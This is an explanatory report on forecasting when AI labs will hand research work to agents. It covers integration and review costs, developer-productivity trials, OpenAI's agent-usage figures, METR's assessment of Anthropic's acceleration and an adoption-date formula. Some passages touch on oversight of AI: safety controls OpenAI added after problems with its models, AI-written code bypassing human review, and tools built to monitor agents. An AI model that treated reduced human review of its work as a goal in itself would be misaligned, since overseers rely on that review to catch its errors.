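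Adoption is faster when people can quickly check whether the technology works. A corn farmer got one result a year, while an engineer can try an agent on twenty small bugs and know the same day how many it fixed. A research director who lets an agent choose the lab's next large training run may wait months for a single result, and still can't tell how the rejected alternative would have done. Labs may therefore adopt agents for such decisions at a pace closer to the farmer's than the engineer's.

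Competition puts pressure on slow adopters. In the south-eastern US, obstacles to private seed companies helped delay hybrid corn. Frontier labs compete closely, so one that falls months behind in using agents could lose customers and researchers. But competition affects the fastest and the typical adopter differently, so a forecast of when the first lab will automate a task should be based on the most aggressive lab, while a forecast for the whole industry must also include cautious labs.

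Different tasks in the same lab may therefore need different precedents. Suppose agents reach cost parity and 10% adoption in January 2027, both for writing experiment code and for choosing large experiments. At OpenAI's pace, agents would write half the lab's experiment code by June 2027 and 90% by November. At the pace of hybrid corn with a growth rate of 1, they would choose half of its large experiments by early 2029 and 90% by mid-2031.

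## Estimating the costs of fitting AI into research work

Historical adoption curves give a rough idea of how long a lab will take to hand work over to agents. A forecaster who knows something about the lab can also estimate the delay from the work the handover requires. Integration cost is everything an organisation spends on making AI usable in its work, apart from inference. It includes one-off work, such as connecting agents to the lab's chips, and work repeated for every task, such as checking what an agent has done.

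### Putting a figure on each cost

The table lists the main integration costs for a hypothetical team of 20 researchers who give agents 1,000 tasks a month. As before, an hour of a researcher's time costs the lab $300.

| Cost | What to measure | Example | When the team pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifying tasks | Time spent writing instructions and answering the agent's questions | 10 minutes, or $50 | Every task |
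| Reviewing output | Time spent deciding whether to accept the work | 30 minutes, or $150 | Every task |
| Repairing errors | Time spent later on mistakes that got past the reviewer | 4 hours on one task in 20, or $60 on average | Every task |
| Access to code and clusters | Engineers' time setting up connections, permissions and test environments, then maintaining them | 400 hours, or $120,000, then 40 hours a month, or $12,000 | Once, then monthly |
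| Security limits | Time spent on approvals and monitoring, plus the value of any work the limits prevent | 60 hours a month, or $18,000, with no work prevented | Monthly |
| Changing who decides what | Training, meetings and lost output while roles change | 20 hours per researcher, or $120,000 in all | Once, and again at each reorganisation |

Per-task costs total $260, monthly costs are $30,000, and one-off costs are $240,000. Over a year of 12,000 tasks, the one-off costs add $20 to each task and the monthly costs add $30. If the team delegated only 50 tasks a month, the one-off costs would add $400 to each task and the monthly costs would add $600.

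In the earlier delegation example, an agent that succeeded 46% of the time saved the lab an average of $204 per task after inference and review. Writing instructions and repairing errors that review missed reduce the saving to $94. With 1,000 tasks a month, the lab saves $94,000, pays $30,000 in monthly costs and recovers its one-off costs in just under four months. With 300 tasks, it saves $28,200, which is less than the monthly costs. If the forecaster's delegation rule already includes the costs of instructions and missed errors, subtracting them here would count them twice.

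A forecast also needs to include calendar time, which can be very different from the hours worked. Setting up access takes one engineer ten weeks at 40 hours a week, or four engineers two and a half weeks if they can divide the work. A security approval might take someone an hour but arrive a month after the request. Changing how people work is probably the hardest item to schedule. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has said that "you absolutely need to retool your workflow" around current models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026), but the quote includes no estimate of how long this takes.

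Estimates based on agents' logs tend to overstate how much AI helps. METR (2026) estimated time savings from the coding transcripts of seven of its own technical staff and warned that the result was probably too high. The transcripts leave out work that people did without AI. The method also compares the agent with a generic experienced engineer, but people mostly do tasks they specialise in, which they finish faster. Timing similar tasks with and without AI is safer.

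### Timing developers with and without AI

METR's 2025 trial, the source of the slowdown mentioned earlier, did this (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). In the trial, 16 developers did 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. Each task was randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

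The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. A lab that asks its staff how much time agents save them could therefore fail to notice when integrating the agents takes more time than they save.

Screen recordings show that when developers could use AI, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it, or about 11 and 5 minutes of a two-hour task. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. They reported that the AI didn't use their unwritten knowledge of their projects. It also slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best. A researcher who has maintained a lab's training code for years may have the same problem.

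The result is now out of date, since most of the developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in a code editor. For a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so a small slowdown remains possible for both groups.

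METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they kept some tasks out of the study for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more of the keenest AI users. The time spent on a task was also hard to measure for developers who ran several agents at once.

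Time saved is also different from value gained. A researcher might use an agent to build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten, but if nobody needed the dashboard, the lab has gained nothing. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in a later survey. Forecasters who use staff surveys should check whether the questions distinguish between the two.

### When coding speeds up but review doesn't

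The METR trials timed individual developers, but in most organisations a colleague has to review the code before anyone can use it. Suppose a team of ten people works 400 hours a week. Each code change takes 30 hours to write and 10 to review, so the team finishes 10 changes a week, spending 300 hours on writing and 100 on review. An agent then makes writing three times as fast.

| What the team does | Hours to write a change | Hours to review it | Changes finished per week |
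|---|---|---|---|
| Works without AI | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Writes with AI, spends the same time on review as before | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Moves people from writing to review | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Also skips human review for a third of changes | 10 | 6.7 on average | 24 |

If nobody changes roles, the team pays for agents and writes 30 changes a week but still finishes 10. The other 20 join a queue for review. After four weeks, 80 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait eight weeks for a reviewer.

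Moving 100 hours a week from writing to review doubles output. The limit is the same as in the bug-hunting example, because review was a quarter of the original work and hasn't become any faster. In *AI boosts worker productivity*, Eastwood reports that the economist Mert Demirer similarly suggests smaller coding teams and more people on the late stages of software development. But some people who can write changes aren't able to review them, so a lab may need months to train more reviewers.

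Clearing the review queue can also create a new queue at a later step. If the lab has enough chips to test only 15 changes a week, the team that can review 20 will still get results from only 15. A forecaster should therefore estimate the capacity of every later step before assuming that faster coding will speed up research.

### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes, which is added to the main code when merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks 802 developers and about 196,000 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

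The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The changes also got larger, so developers weren't simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

AI may not have caused all of the increase. When He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they adopted AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, they estimated that AI had multiplied output by 1.46. They put AI's full effect between that and the overall doubling. Output rose by about 12% when developers started using AI, and rose further as they used it more. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, while light users gained nothing.

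Review had much more trouble keeping up. The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many. People reviewed more pull requests in total, but the company coped mainly by automating review, so the share that people reviewed fell:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
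| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Thorough human review remained slower than before the surge. Nine in ten pull requests that received written comments had previously been finished within about 63 hours. This time peaked at 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026. The company's overall times recovered because more changes bypassed thorough human review.

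Skipping review did not cause an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss outages and code that becomes harder to maintain. In research, they would also miss an experiment that runs without errors but gives a misleading answer, so a lab that copied this company could save time on review but have to spend time on repairs later.

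The company is also a favourable case, since it didn't limit spending on AI tools and had many new projects. AI raised output by about 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller figure isn't statistically distinguishable from zero. This fits the slowdown METR found on mature projects. A lab might see large gains on new experiment code and much smaller ones on the core software that all its training runs share.

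Human review is also less common for AI-written code in AI research itself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public AI R&D code from 224 organisations. It finds that people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and that the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. The gap disappears when the analysis weights the data by contributor, so a few prolific users of AI may account for most of it. Labs' private code could be different.

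### From more code to more releases

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain from AI remains at the end of software development. Using data on more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, they matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, then compared how their activity changed over the following months. The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version for users.

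| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% |

With autonomous agents included, the combined increase in commits is about 180%, compared with 30% for releases. The two figures are not quite comparable, because Demirer and colleagues had no release figure for autonomous agents, which can't publish releases. Without those agents, the increase in commits is about 140%, still far above 30%.

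Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with the same kind of formula that economists use to combine compute and labour. Each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. From the autocomplete results, they estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 and a weight of 0.75 on the earlier stage's output. If human effort stays the same and the earlier stage produces X times as much, the next stage produces

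(0.75 × X^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

times as much. Tripling the earlier stage's output raises the next stage's by 53%, and even an unlimited supply would raise it by only 59%. Applying the formula five times, once for each step from lines of code to releases, gives an increase in releases of less than 10% however much code AI writes.

Interactive agents raised releases by about 20%, twice what the formula allows for a tool that only writes code, probably because agents also help with later stages, such as preparing pull requests. The low elasticity is therefore a reason to expect little from faster coding alone, but not from agents that also take over review and testing.

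The formula is a simplification, as Demirer and colleagues acknowledge, and it assumes that every stage works the same way. Counting releases could also understate the gain if each release now contains more improvements. Demirer and colleagues found that new phone apps and browser extensions became more common but that total use of new apps did not rise. This finding matters less for a lab, because its experiment code doesn't compete for public attention. The closest thing to a release in AI R&D is an improvement that makes it into the lab's main training run, so a forecaster should count those improvements rather than commits.

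### What safety controls cost

Security limits can cost far more than the staff time spent on approvals, because they can stop some of the research. In summer 2026, OpenAI tightened the controls on its research after safety and security problems with its most capable models. Computing for reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, fell sharply while teams adapted their workflows to the new controls. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chip time for reinforcement learning experiments on its Astra-class models went to testing the new safeguards.

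The number of chips allocated to Astra experiments fell by a further 59.2% in the week after OpenAI added restrictions on 7 August. But the allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which OpenAI calculates offset about 85% of the loss. These percentages imply that, for every 100 chips initially used in the workloads it analysed, Astra went from about 25 to 10 and other models from about 75 to 87, so total use fell by only about 2%.

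The value of the research could have fallen by more, since researchers presumably moved the chips to experiments they had ranked lower. If a chip was worth half as much on the other models as on Astra, the lab lost the equivalent of almost 9 of its 100 chips. OpenAI doesn't estimate this loss. Its data cover one week of training experiments and don't measure how much researchers used agents for other work.

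A forecaster should therefore ask which tasks require the restricted model. A two-month restriction may delay adoption by two months if only that model can do a task, but the delay may be close to zero if an older model can do it almost as well. Adding the full length of every restriction to the date for all of AI R&D would overstate the delay, though a forecaster also shouldn't assume there was none just because the chips stayed busy.

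### Which costs fall as models improve

Better models should reduce repairs first, because they make fewer mistakes. They can also shorten instructions if they learn more about a project from its files, although researchers still have to decide what they want. Review may take less time too, either because better work is quicker to check or because AI helps people check it. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut the average time to review a pull request by 23%. In the ten-person team, where people had already moved from writing to review, the same cut would raise output from 20 changes a week to about 23.

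AI review doesn't seem to have solved the difficulties created by extra AI-written code so far. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of the developers it surveyed used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, but its results don't support the idea that this removes those difficulties. The survey can't establish cause and effect, and its interviews suggest that heavy workloads lead people to use AI for review, so the developers who use it most may have had the longest review queues to begin with.

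It is less clear whether waiting for better models or practising with existing ones does more to reduce integration costs. In a study by He and colleagues, output rose with developers' accumulated use, with no clear extra gain for AI users after new models came out. Demirer and colleagues found the opposite among early users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whose gain was stable for months and then rose sharply when a much better model arrived. The findings may be compatible, because He and colleagues' method can't detect an improvement that reached everyone at the company in the same month. Their estimates are also imprecise, because few developers there were still working without AI when the new models came out. A forecaster could reasonably assume that each team gains from its first few months of practice and gains again when a better model arrives.

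A team may have to pay one-off costs again when its tools change. The company that He and colleagues studied introduced Claude Code around July 2025 and dropped its earlier tool, Cursor, in February 2026. A lab that builds its own agents has more control over such changes, but it may replace its tools more often. If the invented team had to repeat its $240,000 of setup every six months instead of every year, the setup cost per task would double from $20 to $40, which is still small compared with the cost of review.

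Reassigning responsibility for decisions depends less on the model. The company He and colleagues studied began approving some changes automatically as more code bypassed human reviewers. He and colleagues recommend deciding in advance which changes can skip human review. Someone has to make that decision and answer for the result, and a better model doesn't determine who that should be.

Security costs could even rise as models improve, since more capable agents can do more damage. Suppose that after a year the invented team's repairs fall from $60 to $12 per task and review from $150 to $75, while instructions still cost $50 and security costs double to $36,000 a month. Integration costs, excluding one-off costs, would fall by about a third, from $290 to $185 per task. If inference also fell from $60 to $12 per task over that year, integration's share of the cost of each task would rise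 from 83% to 94%.

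## Checking the estimate against what AI companies report

A forecaster who has estimated what agents can do, what they cost and how long a lab will take to hand work over to them can check the estimate against records that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026. Spending on agents is the easiest to measure but reveals the least about research. The tasks that researchers delegate reveal more, and the lab's output reveals more still. The speed at which its models improve reveals the most but is the hardest to measure. It helps to write down what the estimate implies for each measure before looking at the figures, because almost any figure is easy to explain afterwards.

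### Spending per researcher

OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at API prices. In September it reported figures for mid-August, and in November it reported figures for October.

| Agent use per researcher per day | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | Over $600 | About $2,400 |
| 90th percentile | Over $7,000 | About $23,000 |

The median roughly quadrupled in two months, which fits Emberson's estimate that use has recently been doubling about every month. Emberson fitted trends whose growth rate can change at certain dates, and growth was very uneven. The software developer Simon Willison describes the September chart as showing a median close to zero in February, about $50 by April and $150 by June. It barely changed into July, then climbed to about $600 by late August.

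A forecast based on June and July would have shown a plateau. If use kept doubling every month for another year, it would reach 4,096 times October's level, or nearly $10 million a day for the median researcher. Neither cheaper inference nor new chips could plausibly support that much use. The doubling time is therefore useful for forecasting the next few months at most.

The surge is consistent with the delegation rule. OpenAI estimates that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help in March and 46% later in the year. In the earlier three-hour example, that change turned an average loss of $3 per task into a saving of $204, so a forecaster using the rule would have expected heavy use to begin between those dates. This is a weak test, though, because use at OpenAI was unlimited and enthusiasm alone could have produced much the same surge.

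OpenAI's November account also compares agent use with the cost of human labour, and the table allows a rough version of that comparison. Of every 100 researchers in October, the ten heaviest users each used at least $23,000 worth of agents a day at API prices, and the next 40 each used at least $2,400. That is an average of at least $3,260 a day across all 100. A researcher's day costs $2,400 at the assumed $300 an hour, so at API prices agents would already cost more than the people directing them. The same calculation for August gives at least $940 a day, or 39% of the cost of labour.

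Spending more on agents than on staff can make sense under the delegation rule, and the lab may pay much less than these figures. If the API price were three times OpenAI's cost of running its models, the $3,260 would fall to about $1,090. Dollar figures also rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model, even if they delegate no new tasks.

Use is also very uneven. In October the top ten of those 100 researchers used at least $230,000 a day between them, while the bottom 50 used at most $120,000. A forecast of a lab's routine use should therefore rely on the median. The heaviest users might show what everyone will do next year, or they might just have jobs that suit agents. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

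Counting the time agents run avoids the problem of changing prices. Before June 2026, OpenAI's agents ran for less time in total than its research staff worked. By mid-August they were running 3.1 times as long as the staff worked, which eWeek converts to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight hours of human work. The total includes subagents (agents started by other agents), so five agents searching for the same bug for an hour count as five hours even if only one finds it.

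We can't convert agent-hours into researcher-equivalents without knowing how much useful work an hour contains. Suppose half the running time goes on failed attempts. The 24.8 hours are then worth about half a researcher's day if each remaining hour replaces 20 minutes of a researcher's work, and more than four and a half days if each replaces three hours. Both assumptions are believable for some tasks, so the 3.1 figure is consistent with widely different amounts of useful work.

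### Which tasks researchers delegate

OpenAI also sorted its agents' output tokens using Epoch AI's task list for AI R&D. In January the largest category was research and infrastructure code. By August every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share of the tokens.

This roughly agrees with the ratings in the earlier five-task example, where coding and monitoring were well ahead of choosing experiments. But token counts are a poor measure of how much responsibility an agent has. An agent might write two million tokens to repair a data pipeline and two thousand to recommend one of three experiments. Planning would then account for 0.1% of the tokens even if the researcher followed the recommendation every time.

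Success rates are a better check. OpenAI uses an AI classifier to judge whether agents succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and groups the tasks by how long a person would probably have taken. Agents succeeded at 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, the figure that attracted most of the attention in November, for example in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The rate varied widely by type of task. Agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but, as Udinmwen reports, failed 75% of the time at complex inference coding, which means writing software that runs trained models efficiently.

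That spread is a reason to revise the task list. The five-task example rated all coding 4. If 4 of the 16 weekly coding hours involve work as hard as inference code, those hours should probably be rated 2. The share of hours that AI can do then falls from 60% to 50%. A forecaster would have had trouble learning this from public benchmarks, where AI looks uniformly strong at coding.

The rise from 23% to 46% is harder to interpret because researchers choose what to delegate, so some of it could come from a change in the mix of tasks. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on inference coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the delegated tasks to three fifths, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% with no improvement in the agents. Monitoring did grow at OpenAI, but the September account doesn't show that it grew nearly that much.

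The bias can also go the other way. As agents improve, researchers give them harder tasks, which keeps the success rate down. A flat success rate alongside rapidly growing delegation could therefore indicate progress. METR's time horizons, measured on tasks that METR chose, also rose steeply over the same months, so better agents probably account for much of the increase at OpenAI.

OpenAI's September charts left out tasks whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. If 32 of 100 tasks succeeded, 38 failed and 30 were unclear, the published rate would be 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 32% to 62%. Unclear outcomes are presumably more common in open-ended research than in coding, so the published rate is least reliable for the tasks that matter most to a forecast of full automation.

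These figures cover only tasks that someone had already chosen to give to an agent, so they mix capability with adoption. A forecaster who treats 46% as the chance that an agent could do any three-hour task in the lab will probably be too optimistic.

### More code and more experiments

Output is closer to what forecasters want to know. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of its own use of AI, Anthropic reported that each engineer was contributing eight times as many lines of code a day as before. The company called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

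In a July note, METR (2026) calculated what the eightfold rise would mean if the new code were as good and as concise as the old. The simplest version of the calculation is

U = M^β

Here U is the researcher's productivity gain, M is how many times more code gets written, and β is the share of time that went to coding before AI. With an M of 8 and a β of one half, U is 2.83. The formula used earlier for bug-hunting would limit U to 2 for the same β, because in that formula everything else takes as long as before. In METR's version, researchers can substitute plentiful code for other effort, for instance by running a quick test instead of having a long argument about the likely result.

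METR also estimated a gain of between 2.33 and 2.66 if AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. All of its models gave gains above 2, but these results depend heavily on the assumption about quality. If the amount of useful code only doubles, M is 2 and the gain is 1.41.

OpenAI counts experiments as well as code. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Use of Codex rose over the same period, but OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power did too. If a lab has four times as many chips and each researcher runs twice as many experiments, the extra chips alone could explain the increase. Comparing teams with similar chip allocations but different levels of agent use would be more informative, although the teams that use agents most may also be those whose work suits agents best.

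The summer's events show the risk of treating inputs as progress. Median spending on agents more than tripled between July and late August, during weeks when OpenAI's new restrictions sharply cut the computing power used for reinforcement learning.

OpenAI also expects the hardest tasks to automate to take up more of researchers' effort as automation proceeds. Code and experiment counts will then grow fastest in the areas that no longer limit progress. A forecast that tracks only these counts could look more and more accurate while the date for full automation moves later.

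### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In its assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, METR tried to measure acceleration itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark results, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

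The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores on a single scale. METR compared how fast the index had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025:

acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 / points gained per year before

Anthropic's estimated pace of progress was 1.9 times its earlier pace, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace, it made roughly as much progress in one year as it had previously made in two.

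METR's full range of 1.1 to 2.9 is wider than the confidence interval because the interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. METR gets only 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. It says this could be because Anthropic's earlier results were understated, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the earlier results were understated, 1.9 is probably too high. METR also says it would not be surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3, so a forecaster should use at least that range.

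Some coverage was broader than the finding. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's conclusion concerns well-specified tasks, and Lorica points out that it's unclear how far it applies to more complex work. An index of tasks with clear answers can't show whether models are improving as quickly at choosing research directions.

### How much of the acceleration is due to AI?

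METR stressed that its 80% figure for AI's share of the acceleration was a very uncertain guess. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025, but did not think faster growth in training compute explained it.

Progress can accelerate for other reasons. In April 2026, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, and that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were driving the change. This new kind of model would have made scores rise faster whether humans or AI wrote the code. METR's baseline period includes the arrival of the first reasoning models, so they are a less likely explanation for what has happened since October 2025, though further gains from reasoning models could still have contributed.

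A more direct challenge comes from Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI makes researchers more productive, a lab has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments, because they now have more ideas to test. Tadepalli combines the two inputs with a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ L^0.55 × C^0.45

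Here L is research labour, whether human or AI, and C is the computing power used for R&D. If AI doubles L and the lab doubles C to match, progress doubles. If the lab keeps C the same, progress rises only 1.46-fold, so the extra labour alone accounts for 46% of the gain. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration is below half, and says this conclusion doesn't depend on the particular equation.

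METR's finding about training compute doesn't address Tadepalli's objection, which is about compute for experiments. But if the lab bought the extra chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was still an indirect cause. For forecasting, it matters more whether the lab can keep buying chips at that rate. If it can't, Tadepalli's version implies much less future acceleration than METR's does.

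If AI accounts for 80% of METR's 0.9 of extra pace, it contributes 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. If AI's share is below half, as Tadepalli argues, the figure is less than 1.45. The earlier five-task example, weighted by how long the project waits for each task, gave 1.33, which is low compared with METR's central estimate but well within the uncertainty.

With R&D compute fixed, the same formula converts the code figures' productivity gain of 2.33 to 2.83 into progress 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, close to METR's central figure. The match is encouraging but partly luck, since it holds only if the new lines of code are as useful as the old ones. A productivity gain of 1.41 would make progress only about 1.2 times as fast. The formula also covers only software, while the index can rise because of larger training runs.

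Converting OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays into 3.1 extra researchers would multiply research labour by 4.1. If progress rose in proportion to labour, it would be 4.1 times as fast, far above anything METR found at Anthropic. The two labs differ, but they don't seem different enough to make it safe to assume proportional progress.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so. Anthropic said it redacted so much of the key evidence because confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

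Outsiders therefore have to take part of the judgement on trust. Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it. The benchmark estimate deserves more weight in a forecast than the 80% attribution, because readers can see more of the evidence for it.

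Anthropic's August risk report shows how much wording can matter. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to the private version, the central estimate was just under 2 and more likely too high than too low, but it was plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR used figures from that version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

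The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, but it determines which side of a policy threshold a company is on. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A forecaster who recorded Anthropic's public statement as "threshold not reached" would lose most of the information in the underlying estimate.

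### Measures that would separate feasibility from adoption

Neither company designed its record to show whether people still do a task because AI can't do it or because nobody has given it to AI. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al., March 2026) proposes 14 measures that labs, governments and outside researchers could track, several of which also cover safety and oversight. The table compares the measures most relevant to feasibility and adoption.

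| Measure | What it mostly tracks | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of AI on R&D tasks | Feasibility | Most cover software engineering, not choosing ideas |
| Randomised trials comparing people and AI | Feasibility in real work | Slow and expensive |
| Staff surveys of speed-up | Perceived benefit | People misjudge the time they save |
| How researchers spend their time | Adoption | Needs careful time-tracking |
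| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Adoption of the hardest work | Someone has to define "high-stakes" |
| Lists of what AI has permission to do | Limits on adoption | AI may have permission and still go unused |
| Number of researchers | Adoption, indirectly | Labs also hire because they are growing |
| Split of computing power between uses | Adoption, indirectly | Use doesn't guarantee useful work |
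| Share of R&D spending that goes to capital | Adoption, indirectly | Rises when a lab buys chips for any reason |

Chan and colleagues consider headcount, the split of computing power and the capital share relatively easy for companies to track. These measures are useful for following one lab over time, but they can't separate feasibility from adoption. For example, a lab's capital share will rise if it doubles its experiments, even if it uses no AI agents.

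Tests and surveys have well-known weaknesses. METR (2026) observed in July that most benchmarks for AI R&D have no human baseline, or have one only for 8 or 40 hours of work. It also thought agents might solve "toy" problems well without being able to improve the highly optimised methods that frontier labs use. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's survey of its staff's model use provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the small sample and how the questions were framed.

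The best combination is probably a randomised trial and a record of how researchers spend their time, covering the same tasks. The lab would have agents attempt tasks drawn at random from everything its researchers do, including work that nobody currently delegates. Random sampling removes the selection that makes OpenAI's 46% hard to interpret. The lab would then compare the agents' results with the hours people still spend on each kind of task.

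Suppose agents succeed at 80% of randomly chosen monitoring tasks, but researchers still spend eight hours a week on monitoring, as they did a year ago. The obstacle is adoption, and the forecaster should look for missing permissions, slow review or lack of trust. If agents succeed at 25% of inference coding tasks and researchers' hours haven't changed, the obstacle is more likely capability, and the forecast should depend on how fast agents improve. If researchers' hours drop even though agents usually fail, the lab may be giving agents only the easy parts of the work, or it may be accepting worse work.

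Permission lists would help explain the first case. If an agent can restart a failed training run but isn't allowed to, the adoption date depends on when the lab changes its rules. A list with dates would also show how quickly a lab grants permission after agents pass its tests. Counts showing that nearly everyone uses a tool, like those in Johnston and colleagues' study of Codex, can't show this.

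OpenAI's November account includes a section on how researchers spend their time, so at least one lab collects some of this information. Labs are unlikely to publish all of it, since details of what their agents can do are commercially valuable. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting for some of the measures, possibly publishing only industry totals. Totals would protect individual companies but make it harder to forecast the first lab to automate a task, because they would hide how much the most aggressive lab differs from the rest.

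## Combining the estimates into a dated forecast

A forecaster can turn a capability date into an adoption date by adding the remaining delays. Most mistakes come from leaving the milestone vague or adding up delays that overlap.

### The procedure

The milestone and the adopter need to be specific enough that two people looking at the same records would agree on whether the milestone has been reached. For example, the milestone could be that agents at one named frontier lab find and fix at least four fifths of the faults in its training runs, with people only approving the repairs. "AI automates debugging" doesn't specify which lab, how much of the debugging, or how much human help. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right, because they are predicting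 different things.

The forecaster then takes the capability date for that milestone, adds the wait until the cost is acceptable, and adds the part of integration that the adopter can't do in advance:

adoption date = T + ln(M × c / w) / ln(d) + I

T is the capability date. The middle term is the delay formula from the section on falling prices, with two adjustments, and counts as zero if negative. M is the cost of an attempt at API prices divided by the most the delegation rule allows, c is the value of the chips in their best other use divided by the API price, and w is the most the adopter is willing to pay divided by the rule's limit. The cost of the work falls by a factor of d each year, and I is the remaining integration time.

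A lab's w might be above 1 because a stalled training run is expensive or because the lab can't hire more researchers. If the forecaster has already accounted for those reasons in the delegation rule, w should be 1. If the capability date comes from a published forecast that already includes cost or use, the forecaster should leave out the delay for that factor.

The lab can do some integration work while it waits for prices to fall, such as connecting agents to its chips and deciding who approves repairs. Other work only becomes apparent once people use the agents. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August interactive agents were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so employees began building tools to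 monitor the agents. A lab could hardly have designed those tools before it knew what its agents would produce.

If the estimate of I comes from a historical adoption curve, the forecaster shouldn't also add time for itemised integration work, because the curve already includes it.

### Three adopters, one capability date

The table applies the formula to three adopters, using invented inputs. In each case, AI can first do the task on 1 January 2028. At that point it costs ten times what the delegation rule allows, and the cost falls by a factor of 13 each year.

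| Adopter | Will pay (w) | Value of chips (c) | Wait for price | Integration | Total wait | Adoption date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab | 5 times the limit | The API price | 0.27 years | 0.25 years | 0.5 years | July 2028 |
| The same lab, with scarce chips | 5 times the limit | 4 times the API price | 0.81 years | 0.25 years | 1.1 years | January 2029 |
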